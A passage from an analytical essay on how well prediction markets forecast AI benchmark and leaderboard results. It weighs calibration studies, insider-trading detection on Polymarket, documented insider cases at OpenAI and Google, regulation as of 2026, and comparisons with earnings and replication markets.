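Contracts on individual days and models can be smaller still. Struct's *Best AI model on June 20?* records 105 traders and about $8,000 in volume, and its *Will any other model be the best AI model on May 1* records ten traders and $150. An employee with a private result could make only a little money in markets this small, and one careless bet could move the price.

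In May 2026, a contract on whether xAI would have the top model by the end of the year had an 84-cent gap between its buying and selling prices, according to Orrery's *Will xAI have a #1 AI model by December 31, 2026?*. Because prices must lie between 0 and 100 cents, the midpoint of a gap that wide must be between 42 and 58 cents. A website that displayed the midpoint would show roughly even odds whatever traders believed.

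### Calibration of technology markets

Neither large study of public prices gives a calibration figure for AI evaluations. Le's categories leave them out, and Schwarz pools AI markets with others on wars, tariffs and interest rates. Schwarz analysed 5,703 settled markets that he considered potentially useful, measuring their accuracy 7, 30 and 90 days before settlement. Among markets that lasted at least 90 days, those with more trading were more accurate, but he found no statistically significant relationship between trading and accuracy in shorter ones. The millions of dollars traded on a monthly AI contract are therefore weak evidence that its price is right.

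One explanation he suggests for the shorter markets is that heavily traded markets tend to be on entertaining subjects, which attract less-informed traders before experts arrive. That would fit the mistakes over GPT-5. He also found that useful markets haven't become more accurate since early 2025.

The monthly contracts are still too few to give a reliable calibration figure. Suppose traders price the favourite at 90% a week before settlement every month, but favourites win only 75% of the time. Over 15 months, there would still be an 8% chance that at least 14 favourites won, which would make the prices look well calibrated. Counting each company's contract separately doesn't help much, because a single leaderboard settles them all and most are priced near zero.

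### Forecasts from people without known inside information

Forecasting tournaments collect probabilities directly from people, so a shortage of buyers or sellers doesn't distort the answer, but they do need enough forecasters. Good Judgment Open's *What organization's AI model will perform best in the 2025 ARC Prize* (2025) attracted 23, against an average of 136 for the site's questions in their first six months. The competition used ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark in the same series as ARC-AGI-3. The final forecast gave OpenAI 29% and "another organization" 28%, and "another organization" was correct. The six named developers together received about 73%, so the forecasters put too much weight on famous companies. They still did better than equal odds on all seven answers, which would have given the correct one 14%.

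The competition imposed licensing obligations on its winners, which may have discouraged large developers from entering. If so, knowing which companies planned to enter would have been more useful than knowing how good their models were.

The same site has a question on which organisation will lead Humanity's Last Exam on 18 December 2026. The exam consists of 2,500 difficult questions across more than 100 subjects. *Which organization's model will be ranked first as of 18 December 2026* (Good Judgment Open, 2026) settles on a ranking by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and a tie goes to whichever model reached the score first. Unlike the Arena contracts, it doesn't rely on votes or an alphabetical tie-break, though a developer can still decide when to release its model.

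Selective disclosure affects questions about safety testing more directly. In November 2025, less than two months before the deadline, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024) gave Google DeepMind a 50% chance, Microsoft 25% and Meta 14%. Outsiders can count only public evaluations, so a low forecast may mean that forecasters expect a company not to test its models or to keep the tests private. A single probability combines these possibilities, which the publication and sealed contracts described earlier would separate.

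Forecasts of AI capability have often been too low. In the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters with strong track records gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would achieve a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI specialists gave 8.6%. An AI system did so in July 2025. The error on Kalshi's contract on an Arena score of 1,550 was in the opposite direction. The two forecasts aren't directly comparable, because Arena rates each model against rivals that are also improving, while an exam's questions stay the same.

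In 2021 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts from the company Hypermind on several AI benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% by the end of June 2022. The actual best score was about 50%, from Google's Minerva model. Google published the result in the last days before the deadline, so its researchers could have given a far better forecast shortly before publication.

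## Trading by insiders on public prediction markets

Someone who has seen an unpublished result, as Google's researchers had with Minerva's, can now try to profit from it on a public exchange. Polymarket records its trades on a blockchain, a public ledger, so anyone can see what each account bought and when, but not who owns the account. Several research teams have searched that ledger for signs of inside knowledge.

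### Telling skill from luck

In *Prediction Market Accuracy* (2026), Roberto Gómez-Cram, Yunhan Guo, Theis Ingerslev Jensen and Howard Kung report the broadest of these searches, which covers 1.72 million accounts and $13.76 billion in trades from 2023 to 2025. *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill* (Nechepurenko, 2026) describes their "sign-randomisation" test. For each account, they keep the event, contract, size, price and time of every trade, but randomly choose for each event whether to swap the account's purchases and sales. They then calculate what the account would have earned, and repeat the process 10,000 times. They call an account skilled if its real profit beats more than 95% of the simulated ones. They randomise whole events because someone who buys "Trump wins" and sells "Harris wins" has in effect made one bet.

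About 3.1% of accounts passed the test. Another 29% made money, but no more than chance could explain, and the rest lost money. The skilled accounts' orders predicted both the next price movement and the final outcome, so Gómez-Cram and colleagues attribute most price discovery to this small group. They also ran the test on a random part of each account's events and then on the remainder. Of the accounts that passed the first time, 44% passed again, compared with about 10% of skilled managers in studies of mutual funds.

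The test, as Nechepurenko describes it, seems easy to pass for people who buy favourites. If someone with no skill buys ten contracts on ten different events at a fair price of 95 cents each, all ten will pay out about 60% of the time. Picking sides at random would match that record only once in 1,024 tries, so the buyer would be classed as skilled. A habitual buyer of favourites would often pass twice, which could explain part of the 44%. Akey, Grégoire and colleagues (2026), in *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million Polymarket trades and found only modest persistence from month to month, which they say may come from sample selection instead of skill.

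Even real skill doesn't imply inside information. A trader can beat the market by reading injury news quickly or running a good weather model, and the trader who noticed in August 2025 that others were misreading Arena's leaderboard didn't need inside information. Macey and Enriques (2026), in *Different Markets, Different Regulatory Priorities*, point out that the average skilled account was active in 78 markets, far more than one person could have inside information about through a job. Akey and colleagues also think insider trading is unlikely to explain the profits of the largest winners. About 90% of the volume in Gómez-Cram's data is in sport, politics and cryptocurrency, so the results may not apply to markets on AI.

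The test also can't detect someone who trades on a single secret. A bet on one event has only two possible directions, so a coin toss would match a perfect bet half the time. Even an account that profits on every event needs at least five events before chance becomes an unlikely explanation (1 in 32). Gómez-Cram and colleagues looked at three accounts that bet heavily on the removal of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, shortly before American forces captured him in January 2026. The test classed all three as lucky.

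### Looking for people who bet once

Gómez-Cram and colleagues therefore searched for one-time insiders separately. In the April 2026 version of their paper, they flagged an account if its owner opened it in the seven days before an event, traded only in that event, made a profit of at least $1,000 on at least $1,000 of trading, and then stopped. They found 1,950 such accounts, with a median profit of about $2,760. Nechepurenko notes that a new user drawn in by a famous event, or someone collecting a sign-up bonus, could fit the same description.

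In June, the researchers tightened their criteria for identifying likely insiders. According to Macey and Enriques, the revised count is 967 accounts, which made about 0.2% of the trades by volume and took 1.3% of the profits. Likely insiders appeared in 6% of markets. The count is a rough guide at best, because it halved within two months when the definition changed.

The evidence on how these traders affected prices comes from the April version. Flagged accounts moved prices 7 to 12 times more per dollar than skilled traders did, crypto.news reports. Their bets also predicted outcomes, but this was almost guaranteed because Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged only accounts that had made a profit. A more informative result is that markets with more trading by flagged accounts didn't have significantly smaller pricing errors.

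Mitts and Ofir (2026), in *From Iran to Taylor Swift*, scored each pair of an account and a market. High scores went to accounts that bet unusually large amounts compared with other traders or with their own other bets, made high profits, timed their bets well ahead of the event, and traded in one direction. They flagged 210,718 pairs from February 2024 to February 2026, with total profits of about $143 million. In March they said this total was almost certainly a lower bound on anomalous profit. By August they had dropped that claim and said the total does not measure insider trading.

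In the August figures, the flagged traders were on the winning side 75.0% of the time, but their purchase prices already implied a rate of 74.35%, so they beat the odds by only 0.7 percentage points. Those with the highest scores earned $171.8 million more than prices implied, while those with lower scores fell $52.8 million short. Profit was one of the five components of the score, so some of the top scorers' advantage comes from selecting winners afterwards. An outsider who copied every flagged trade would have learned very little, even though the flags depended partly on how the bets turned out.

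### Measuring what reached the price

For someone who only wants to read the price, it matters less who traded than how far the price moved before the news. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Information Leakage at Population Scale*, measures this with a score:

leakage = (price just before the news − opening price) / (final value − opening price)

If a contract on a model's launch opens at 20 cents, stands at 44 cents a minute before the announcement and later pays $1, the score is 0.24/0.80, or 0.30. That means 30% of the total move came before the news. Traders may have been reacting to an interview or to a new entry in the company's public code, so the score isn't proof of a leak.

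The method was hard to use. Nechepurenko could compute the score for 88 of 12,708 markets on military, corporate and regulatory events, and only 12 of those scores stayed stable when the assumed time of the news shifted a little. A second attempt to date the events in 50 markets gave the same day as the first only 58% of the time. Most scores were negative, partly because a contract with a deadline loses value each day that nothing happens.

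The sample of known insider cases is smaller still. Nechepurenko listed 32 markets from eight publicly documented episodes but could score only one, on the American regulator's approval of a Bitcoin fund. Its score was 0.012, meaning almost no information had reached the price beforehand. Another 14 markets had questions too ambiguous to tie to a single moment, such as whether one country had carried out a "strike" on another. AI launches should be easier to date, because the developer announces them at a known minute.

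Suspected insider trading moves prices much more in some episodes than in others. Before the 2025 Nobel Peace Prize announcement, the winner's contract rose from below 2% to well above 70% within hours, and anyone watching could have guessed the result. In the Maduro case, one account spent about $38,500 at an average of 7.4 cents and made roughly $485,000. It could buy that many contracts so cheaply only because the price barely reacted. An hour before news of the American and Israeli strike on Iran in February 2026, Polymarket's price implied a 17% chance of a strike that day, although suspected insiders had been buying. A large insider profit is therefore a poor sign that the price was informative, because the trader makes the most money when other people fail to notice the trades.

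### The cases closest to AI evaluations

The known cases near AI all involve a product launch or a company's other private data:

| Case | What people bet on | Money involved | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Release date | Over $13,000 in profit for four accounts | Suspicion only |
| OpenAI's web browser | Launch | $309,486 staked by 13 new accounts | Suspicion only |
| OpenAI employee | Not public | Not public | OpenAI dismissed the employee |
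| Google engineer | "Year in Search" rankings | About $1.2 million in profit | Criminal and civil charges, not proven |

The 13 accounts had never traded before, and all placed their bets in the 40 hours before the browser appeared. Briefly's *OpenAI Fires an Employee for Prediction Market Insider Trading*, a summary of WIRED's reporting, says the data firm Unusual Whales flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts on events involving OpenAI. *ForesightFlow* (2026), the paper that introduced the leakage score, lists several OpenAI launches among the documented cases of informed trading. The pattern is hard to explain as coincidence, but new accounts can also belong to one enthusiastic gambler who splits a bet, or to people following a public rumour.

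OpenAI told its staff in early 2026 that it had dismissed an employee. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, Fidji Simo, who runs the company's applications business, wrote that the employee had used confidential information "in connection with external prediction markets (e.g. Polymarket)". OpenAI has not named the employee or said which contracts they traded, so outsiders cannot link the dismissal to the browser accounts.

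American prosecutors and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of these contracts, filed parallel cases against the Google engineer on 27 May 2026. They allege that he used internal systems to look up the company's unpublished list of the year's most popular searches, then traded 23 contracts based on it with nearly perfect accuracy. The allegations were still unproven in August 2026.

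No publicly known case concerns a model's evaluation score, though the OpenAI employee's undisclosed trades could have. The Google case is the most similar. Google had a finished result that it planned to publish on a date it chose, and an exchange offered contracts on that result. If the allegations are true, one employee was able to earn $1.2 million because the market prices were badly wrong, and they must have failed to reflect much of the result while he was buying.

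### The case for letting insiders trade

Macey and Enriques, two law professors, make the fullest argument for tolerating informed traders. In their view, a prediction market benefits society only through its forecast, which journalists, businesses and officials can read without betting, and a better-informed trader usually improves it. A stock market also raises money for companies and holds people's savings, so it is useful even when prices are somewhat wrong. The people who lose on prediction markets chose to take part, and the markets are small. All outstanding contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket's American platform were worth less than $500 million in mid-2026.

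The gambling-law professor I. Nelson Rose calls such bets "ethically repulsive" in *Did Insiders Bet on War with Iran?* (2026), but says that anyone who wants to know what will happen should let the people who will make it happen place big bets.

The trading studies support this only in part. Gómez-Cram and colleagues find that skilled readers of public information account for most of a market's accuracy. If so, prices on elections and interest rates would be nearly as accurate without insiders. But skill with public data can't reveal whether a model scored 84% or 91% on a private test if the developer hasn't published the result. Insiders should therefore matter most for contracts on unpublished scores, where there is the least evidence that their trades affect the price.

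### What it costs employers and other traders

Employers object that the information belongs to them. A developer spends heavily to produce a test result and may plan a launch around it. If staff trade on the result, a rival who watches the price can learn when the launch is coming or how strong the model is. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Prediction market traders mimic potential military insiders, threatening operational security* describes how wealthy traders and automated accounts copied the positions of possible insiders around the strikes on Iran in June 2025 and February 2026. Such copying brings the price closer to the truth but also makes the secret harder to keep.

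Macey and Enriques think that most prediction markets don't create this problem, since no company loses money when a price reveals who will win an election. They make an exception for contracts on specific corporate events, such as mergers, which they accept may deserve as much scrutiny as share trading. Contracts on a developer's unreleased results seem to fall within that exception, so the general case for tolerance is weaker for AI evaluations than for most of what people bet on.

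Other traders lose money because market makers set prices to cover their own losses to insiders. Suppose a contract on an unpublished result is equally likely to pay $1 or nothing. One order in ten comes from someone who has seen the result, and the rest are random. When a market maker receives a buy order, the chance that the contract will pay is 55%, so it must charge 55 cents to break even. Similarly, it can pay a seller only 45 cents. If three orders in ten come from insiders, the prices become 65 and 35 cents, and an ordinary buyer pays 15 cents more than the contract's expected value of 50 cents.

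Some of those bettors will leave. Macey and Enriques reply that bettors who leave lose only some entertainment, and that exchanges depend on trading fees and can protect their own customers. That answers the complaint about fairness but not the effect on the forecast. In Kyle's model, having fewer random traders leaves the price just as accurate but reduces the insider's profit. An employee who would risk a career by trading may decide that a small profit isn't worth it, and then the price won't reflect what the employee knows. It is unclear how many bettors insiders have driven away, since the argument so far rests on reasoning rather than counts.

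### Traders who can change the outcome

Macey and Enriques worry more about traders who can decide an outcome, such as a manager who bets on a release date and then sets it, than about those who only know it. They call contracts that invite such trades "corruption-prone". The head of a large cryptocurrency exchange once ended an earnings call by reading out every word that people had bet he would say. In July 2026, the CFTC found that former congressman George Santos had posted misleading messages about his plans while trading a Kalshi contract on whether he would attend the State of the Union address. He had to give up about $17,600, pay a $17,500 penalty and stay out of the market for three years.

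Macey and Enriques take their remedy from insurance law. For two and a half centuries, British law has refused to recognise life insurance that a stranger takes out on somebody as a bet, because it gives the holder a reason to want that person dead. The rule applies even if the holder has done nothing to harm that person. Macey and Enriques similarly want exchanges to refuse contracts whose outcome one person or a small group can decide, unless safeguards such as independent verification, limits on the size of bets or a ban on certain traders remove that influence.

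By that standard, contracts on AI results vary a good deal:

- A launch date is easy to corrupt. Someone who buys 5,000 "not by 30 June" contracts at 20 cents spends $1,000 and makes $4,000 if the launch slips by a day.
- A score that only the developer reports is nearly as bad, because staff can choose the harness, the reasoning effort and whether to publish at all.
- A score from an outside body on a fixed date is much safer, although that body's own staff may be able to influence the settlement.

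Refusing the first two kinds of contract would mean losing some useful forecasts, such as those of launch dates. Macey and Enriques cite an opposing view among legal scholars, that regulators should allow such contracts and punish manipulation severely afterwards. Punishing manipulation of AI launches would be difficult, because developers delay models for many legitimate reasons, and a one-day delay looks the same whether it was made to fix a bug or to win a bet.

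### The rules as of August 2026

Dubach's *The Absolute Insider Mess of Prediction Markets* summed up the record in early 2026 as "three cases, three months, zero enforcement", but this soon changed.

In the first quarter of 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both revised their rules to bar employees from trading contracts tied to their employers. In February, Kalshi announced that it had closed two insider cases, one of which involved an employee of the YouTube creator MrBeast (Roberts, 2026, *Kalshi cofounder levels off-color remark at MrBeast employee caught for insider trading*). The new rules clearly cover an OpenAI engineer who bets on an OpenAI model. They may not cover a benchmark maintainer's employee who bets on the same model, because the contract is tied to a different company.

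The CFTC, which regulates these markets, relies on its Rule 180.1, from 2011. The rule prohibits trading on non-public information, or passing it on, when doing so breaks a duty of trust and confidence. It does not require traders to have equal information. An employee who sells after reading a confidential test report probably breaks such a duty, but a student who finds a model's name in public code doesn't. Since the duty is owed to the source of the information, a developer could perhaps lawfully permit its staff to trade, though the exchanges' own rules would still prevent this. In June 2026 the CFTC proposed making the misuse of such information a factor in deciding whether to forbid a contract.

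In April 2026, prosecutors brought their first criminal case over insider trading on a prediction market. They accused an army sergeant of making over $400,000 on Polymarket by trading on classified plans for the operation in Venezuela. General fraud law is a less certain tool, because a federal appeals court ruled in 2025 that a company's confidential information counts as property under those laws only if it has commercial value to the company. A strong unreleased benchmark score plausibly has such value, but no court has considered one. A separate law restricts how federal employees, such as those who might test models for the government, trade on what they learn at work.

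OpenAI prohibits staff from using confidential information for personal gain and explicitly includes prediction markets in the ban. Public information doesn't show whether Anthropic and Google have equally specific rules, although the charges against the Google engineer are based on his alleged misuse of information the company had entrusted to him.

### What enforcement would do to accuracy

No published study appears to compare prices before and after a ban on insiders. A ban's likely effect depends on how much an insider can gain. Suppose an employee who knows a private score can buy 5,000 contracts at 46 cents before the price moves, for a profit of $2,700. A 2% chance of losing a job that pays $300,000 a year has an expected cost of $6,000, counting one year's salary, so the trade isn't worth the risk. Someone who can put ten times as much into a monthly "best AI model" contract might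 still take it. Modest enforcement therefore removes insiders first from small markets on exact scores, where outsiders have the fewest other ways to learn the answer.

Insiders who keep trading will try to make their bets look ordinary. A large bet from a new account is conspicuous on Polymarket's public ledger, and a tool that one entrepreneur built, partly with a $25,000 grant from Polymarket, picked out the browser trades. But the ledger doesn't show the account owner's name or where their information came from. An insider can use an old account, spread a bet over several days or ask a friend to place it. The price would then rise more slowly and look more like ordinary optimism.

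Banning insiders may still reduce accuracy only slightly across all such markets, because insiders seem to trade in so few of them. In a hypothetical set of contracts on scores that developers have measured but not published, every price is 0.50 without insiders, for a Brier score of 0.25. Where an insider trades, the price moves to 0.90 on the correct side, for a score of 0.01. If insiders trade in 6% of the markets, the share that Gómez-Cram and colleagues found across Polymarket, the average score is about 0.236. A fully effective ban would raise it only to 0.25. The loss of accuracy would be much greater if insiders were active in half of these markets, and nobody knows the share for AI evaluations.

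## Markets on company earnings and on scientific replications

Too few contracts on AI evaluations have settled to show how much private information reaches their prices. Hundreds of contracts on company earnings and on scientific replications have settled, and researchers have scored them. A company's finance staff know its quarterly profit before they announce it, much as a developer's staff know an unpublished score. In a replication market, researchers bet on whether a published finding will hold up when the study is repeated, and nobody knows the result yet. Replication markets therefore test how well traders pool their judgement, but they can't show whether prices reflect private information.

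### Contracts on a profit figure that staff already know

Polymarket introduced earnings contracts in September 2025 with Stocktwits, a social platform for traders, according to The Block's *Polymarket brings prediction markets to company earnings after US clearance* (2025). Each contract pays $1 if a company's earnings per share exceed the analysts' average forecast as of the day the contract opened. For Nvidia's November 2025 announcement, that forecast was $1.25.

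The main study of these contracts is *Financial Prediction Markets* (Gómez-Cram, Guo and colleagues, 2025), from the same team that searched for skilled accounts on Polymarket. The study covers 299 contracts from the first two months. On average, the contracts opened about eight days before the announcement, when the quarter had usually been over for weeks. Apple's quarter, for example, ended on 27 September, and the company announced results on 30 October.

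Trading was thin, at about $23,000 per contract, and the average contract had a new price in only 6% of the minutes it was open. LeCompte reports in *Whale Wisdom* that a later sample of 435 earnings markets had a median of 184 traders. The FrontierMath contract described earlier drew 365 traders, so the typical earnings market is no bigger than some AI markets.

### How much better than always guessing "beat"

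Gómez-Cram and colleagues report that one day before the announcement, the price was on the correct side of 50 cents for 77% of companies, compared with 62% for analysts. A newer study by Daniel Rabetti, Jiaqi Shao and Che Zhang reports a much wider gap, 78.5% against 43.7%, according to FitzGerald (2026), in *Polymarket Bettors Called Earnings Right 78.5% of the Time*. The study covers 469 contracts up to February 2026 (LeCompte, *Prediction Markets Are Better than Humans as Earnings Analysts?*).

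Companies beat the forecast in 74% of the 299 contracts sampled, which makes both comparisons less impressive than they look. Always predicting "beat" would have been right only three percentage points less often than the market, and much more often than the analysts.

The analysts' 62% is also an odd measure, because analysts forecast a profit figure, not whether a company will beat their average forecast. Gómez-Cram and colleagues counted an upward revision after the contract opened as a prediction of "beat" and a downward one as "miss", which gave them 171 cases. The analysts' score differs by 18 points between the two studies, even though the samples overlap in time, so it probably depends heavily on how researchers convert a profit forecast into a yes or no.

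A better test is what happened when traders expected a miss, since always guessing "beat" never picks those companies out. The shares below follow from the study's rounded figures:

| Days before the announcement | Contracts | Price on the correct side of 50 cents | Companies priced below 50 cents that did miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 139 | 68% | about 27% |
| 5 | 258 | 74% | about 50% |
| 3 | 290 | 76% | about 58% |
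| 1 | 294 | 77% | about 61% |

A week ahead, companies with low-priced contracts were no more likely to miss than companies overall, about 26% of which missed. By the last day, companies with low prices were more than twice as likely to miss as companies overall. The seven-day figure is based on only about 20 low-priced contracts, and many other contracts hadn't opened yet, so part of the improvement may come from a difference in which companies were included.

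The brokerage Wolfe Research found a similar pattern. JBizNews' *Anonymous Polymarket Bettors Predict Earnings Better Than Wall Street* reports that when bettors expected a miss, companies missed 44% of the time, compared with 18% historically. When bettors were very confident of a beat, companies beat 90% of the time, compared with the usual 81%.

The Brier score shows how much information prices still lacked on the last day. The averages and regression results that Gómez-Cram and colleagues report imply a score of about 0.165. Forecasting 74% for every company would have scored 0.192. Finance staff at each company, who already had the figure, would have scored close to 0. Prices had therefore removed only about a seventh of the uncertainty that those staff could have removed, and some of that reduction must have come from public news. This is the closest thing available to a measurement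 of how much private knowledge reaches prices in this kind of market, and it suggests that very little does.

### Allowing for what management wants people to think

Earnings markets handle one kind of selective disclosure well. Managers often steer analysts towards a low forecast before the quarter's results come out so that the company can beat it, a practice called the walk-down. About 45% of companies beat the forecast in 1983, and about 75% do now. Traders allow for this. The average price on the last day was 70 cents, and Gómez-Cram and colleagues couldn't rule out chance as the cause of the gap between prices and outcomes.

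But traders can get the average right without knowing anything about a particular company, so Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, considers calibration a poor standard for judging a market.

According to FitzGerald, the markets' advantage over analysts was largest for companies whose profits depend mostly on their own circumstances, and for those that report "non-GAAP" earnings, which leave out items management chooses. This choice is a little like a developer's choice of harness. Trading by insiders, who know what management has left out, could explain the larger advantage. But traders may simply have learned that managers with more freedom over the figure are more likely to reach the threshold.

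Earnings traders could learn this because every listed company reports every quarter. That has given them decades of the kind of feedback that made players in the laboratory game about hidden numbers more sceptical. Traders in AI markets mostly lack such feedback.

### From a price to an expected profit

A price of 74 cents says how likely a company is to beat $2.00 a share, but not what profit traders expect. Gómez-Cram and colleagues convert one into the other by assuming that surprises (actual profit minus the analysts' forecast, divided by the share price) follow the same distribution for every company, shifted up or down according to how optimistic traders are. The formula is

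implied profit = analysts' forecast − share price × *G*⁻¹(1 − *p*)

where *p* is the price of the contract. *G*⁻¹(1 − *p*) is the level that a fraction 1 − *p* of past surprises fall below, measured from the average surprise.

In an invented example, a share costs $100, analysts forecast a profit of $2.00 a share, and past surprises at that share price averaged 10 cents, with 26% of companies failing to beat the forecast. If a contract on the company beating its forecast trades at 74 cents, that matches the 74% of companies that did so in the past, so the implied profit is the forecast plus the average surprise, or $2.10. A contract price of 50 cents instead puts the median profit at the forecast. If the median past surprise was 8 cents, 2 cents below the average, the implied profit is $2.02.

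The converted forecasts were less biased than the analysts' own, with actual profit exceeding them 46% of the time, against 75% for the analysts. But the typical error was almost the same, at 1.29% of the share price for the converted forecasts and 1.30% for the analysts'. The method makes the bias easy to remove. In the example, a price of 74 cents for every company would add 10 cents to every forecast, exactly the average surprise. So the improvement mainly shows that traders knew how often companies beat analysts' forecasts, not that they could predict the size of each company's profit.

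The same conversion could in principle turn a contract on whether a model scores at least 90% into an expected score. It would need a few hundred earlier surprises on comparable tests, which no AI benchmark has.

### Public news or leaked figures

*Financial Prediction Markets* (March 2026 version) does not directly test whether insiders moved prices. It does show that price changes tended to come before analysts' revisions, which could mean either that information leaked or that analysts take longer to update.

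Analysts reacted more slowly than traders in the market on Tesla's earnings. On 2 October 2025 the company announced that it had delivered more cars than expected. The contract's price rose from 44 cents at 9:02 a.m. to 80 cents by 9:53, and analysts raised their forecasts afterwards. Both groups were reacting to a press release, and Tesla's earnings later fell short of expectations.

The contract on JPMorgan's earnings for the last quarter of 2025 shows that prices can be slow to reflect even public news. It traded at about 95 cents until 7 January, when the bank announced that it would take over the Apple Card and set aside $2.2 billion for possible loan losses. Some of the bank's staff must have known about the deal before then, but the price didn't reflect it. One trader began selling the next day, and the price dipped to 85 cents before recovering to about 90. On 11 January the same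 trader posted a comment explaining that the provision would reduce earnings by about 64 cents a share and that the contract's threshold didn't allow for it. The price then drifted down to about 40 cents, and JPMorgan missed the threshold. The trader, who had relied on the bank's public press release, made over $3,500.

Prices also tended to overshoot. A price that rose by 10 cents in the few days before the last reading was on average about 4.5 cents too high. The result is only just statistically significant and disappears over longer periods. Still, it fits traders chasing news better than it fits insiders quietly buying, because a price that responds too weakly to insiders' buying should end up too low.

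The best evidence of leaks concerns auditors, who see many companies' figures before publication. JBizNews reports that researchers at London Business School and Yale, where Gómez-Cram and his co-authors work, found that earnings markets were more accurate for the clients of one accounting firm, which they declined to name. The comparison is clever because public news should help traders about equally whichever firm audits the company. But some firm's clients will always have the most accurate markets. If the researchers tested four large firms separately at the usual 5% level, at least one would show a significant result by chance about 19% of the time.

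*KPMG-Audited Companies are Trading Strangely on Polymarket*, by the blogger eventwaves, describes odd trading in contracts on KPMG's clients but explicitly makes no allegations. The Stochastic Parrot's *Roughly $22,000 of Near-Perfect Earnings Bets on KPMG's Audit Clients* (2026), an automated summary of coverage by 13 outlets, mentions an August inquiry into a KPMG employee, followed by reports that charges were coming. Nobody had filed charges by 15 September 2026.

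If an auditor's employee leaked results, the trades would be easier to spot than an AI insider's because they would form a pattern across dozens of companies. Someone at an AI developer usually knows one company's private results and may have only one or two contracts to bet on.

### Betting on whether a study will replicate

In 2015, Anna Dreber and colleagues published the first large test of replication markets, using findings from psychology journals. Colin Camerer and colleagues followed with markets on economics experiments in 2016 and on studies from *Nature* and *Science* in 2018. Forsell and colleagues ran markets on another psychology project, in which many laboratories repeated each study. Gordon, Viganola and colleagues pooled the data from all four projects in *Predicting replicability* (2021).

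The organisers recruited mostly academics, gave them tokens to trade and later converted their winnings into money. An automated market maker using the logarithmic scoring rule kept trading open for up to two weeks. Before trading, everyone answered a survey about the same findings, so the comparison between markets and surveys involves the same people:

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Surveys right |
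|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% |
| Economics (Camerer and colleagues, 2016) | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology, many laboratories (Forsell and colleagues) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues, 2018) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% |

The difference between the markets' 73% and the surveys' 66% could easily be chance (p = 0.29). Markets have a clearer lead on average error (the distance between the forecast and the outcome), at 0.384 against 0.423 for surveys. This is partly because averaging survey answers produces forecasts that are too close to 50%. When Gordon and colleagues instead used the share of respondents who thought a finding more likely than not to replicate, the surveys' error fell to 0.39, close to the markets'.

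Traders were too optimistic. The average final price was 63 cents, but only 49% of the findings replicated. Low prices were much more reliable than high ones. Of the 31 findings that traders expected to fail, 28 did, but 25 of the other 72 failed too. Some of those failed findings may still be true, because the older replications were too small to confirm every real effect.

Much of the traders' information was in the original papers. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as the study's if there were no real effect. Findings with an original p-value of 0.005 or less replicated about 74% of the time, and the rest about 28%. Someone who used only this cutoff, predicting success for the first group and failure for the second, would therefore have been right about 73% of the time. The market was right equally often, though nobody could have been sure in advance that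 the rule would work so well.

Prices also settled quickly. On average, 65% of the eventual reduction in error came within the first hour and 90% within a week, and later trades mostly added noise. This makes sense when nobody learns the answer before trading ends. But in a market on an AI result that staff might see at any time, trades in the final days could be the most informative.

A later paper, *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, used market prices to help choose which of 41 studies to repeat. It again found that markets and surveys mostly agree, with a correlation of 0.90 between prices and survey answers. For the 26 studies with a replication result, survey answers had a correlation of 0.48 with the outcome, so they were informative but far from reliable.

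These results are most relevant to tests that nobody has run yet, such as whether a developer's next model will cross a risk threshold. A developer that wants its staff's pooled opinion on that could probably get most of a market's benefit from a survey, which is cheaper and doesn't show everyone a running price.

### How closely these markets resemble those on AI evaluations

| | Company earnings | Replications | AI evaluations |
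|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the result during trading | Finance staff and auditors | Nobody | Often the developer's staff, sometimes outside testers |
| Publication | A legal duty for listed companies | The replication team reports successes and failures | Mostly the developer's choice |
| Timing | Date known in advance | After the replication | Usually the developer's choice |
| What counts | A named profit figure, though some companies exclude items | A rule that the organisers state beforehand | Can depend on harness, effort and model version |
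| Earlier outcomes to learn from | Thousands every quarter | 103 in the pooled data | Few, and tests keep changing |
| Traders | Median of 184 in one sample | Volunteers, mostly academics | From about ten to over 10,000 |

The main obstacle to applying evidence from replication markets is that no one privately knew the results during trading. The markets' accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a price will reflect a score that a developer has already measured.

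The main difference between markets on AI evaluations and markets on company earnings is that a company is legally required to publish its results even after a bad quarter, while an AI developer can leave a bad result unpublished. The number of traders is similar. Auditors check earnings figures, but this difference matters less if the AI contract uses a score from an independent tester.

Suppose companies could also choose whether to publish their earnings. Out of 100 companies, 74 beat the forecast and publish, while only half of the 26 that missed do so. The public record then has 87 results, 85% of them beats. Traders who learned from that record would price a typical contract at 85 cents, although the true chance of a beat was 74%. With the refund contract described earlier, that price would look perfectly calibrated. Neither traders nor researchers checking the prices afterwards could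 discover the 13 unpublished misses.

The AI contracts most like earnings contracts are therefore those on results that someone other than the developer has promised to publish whatever they show, such as an independent laboratory's test of an already public model. Even for those, traders would have only a few earlier results from which to judge how far a developer's claims tend to exceed the independent score.
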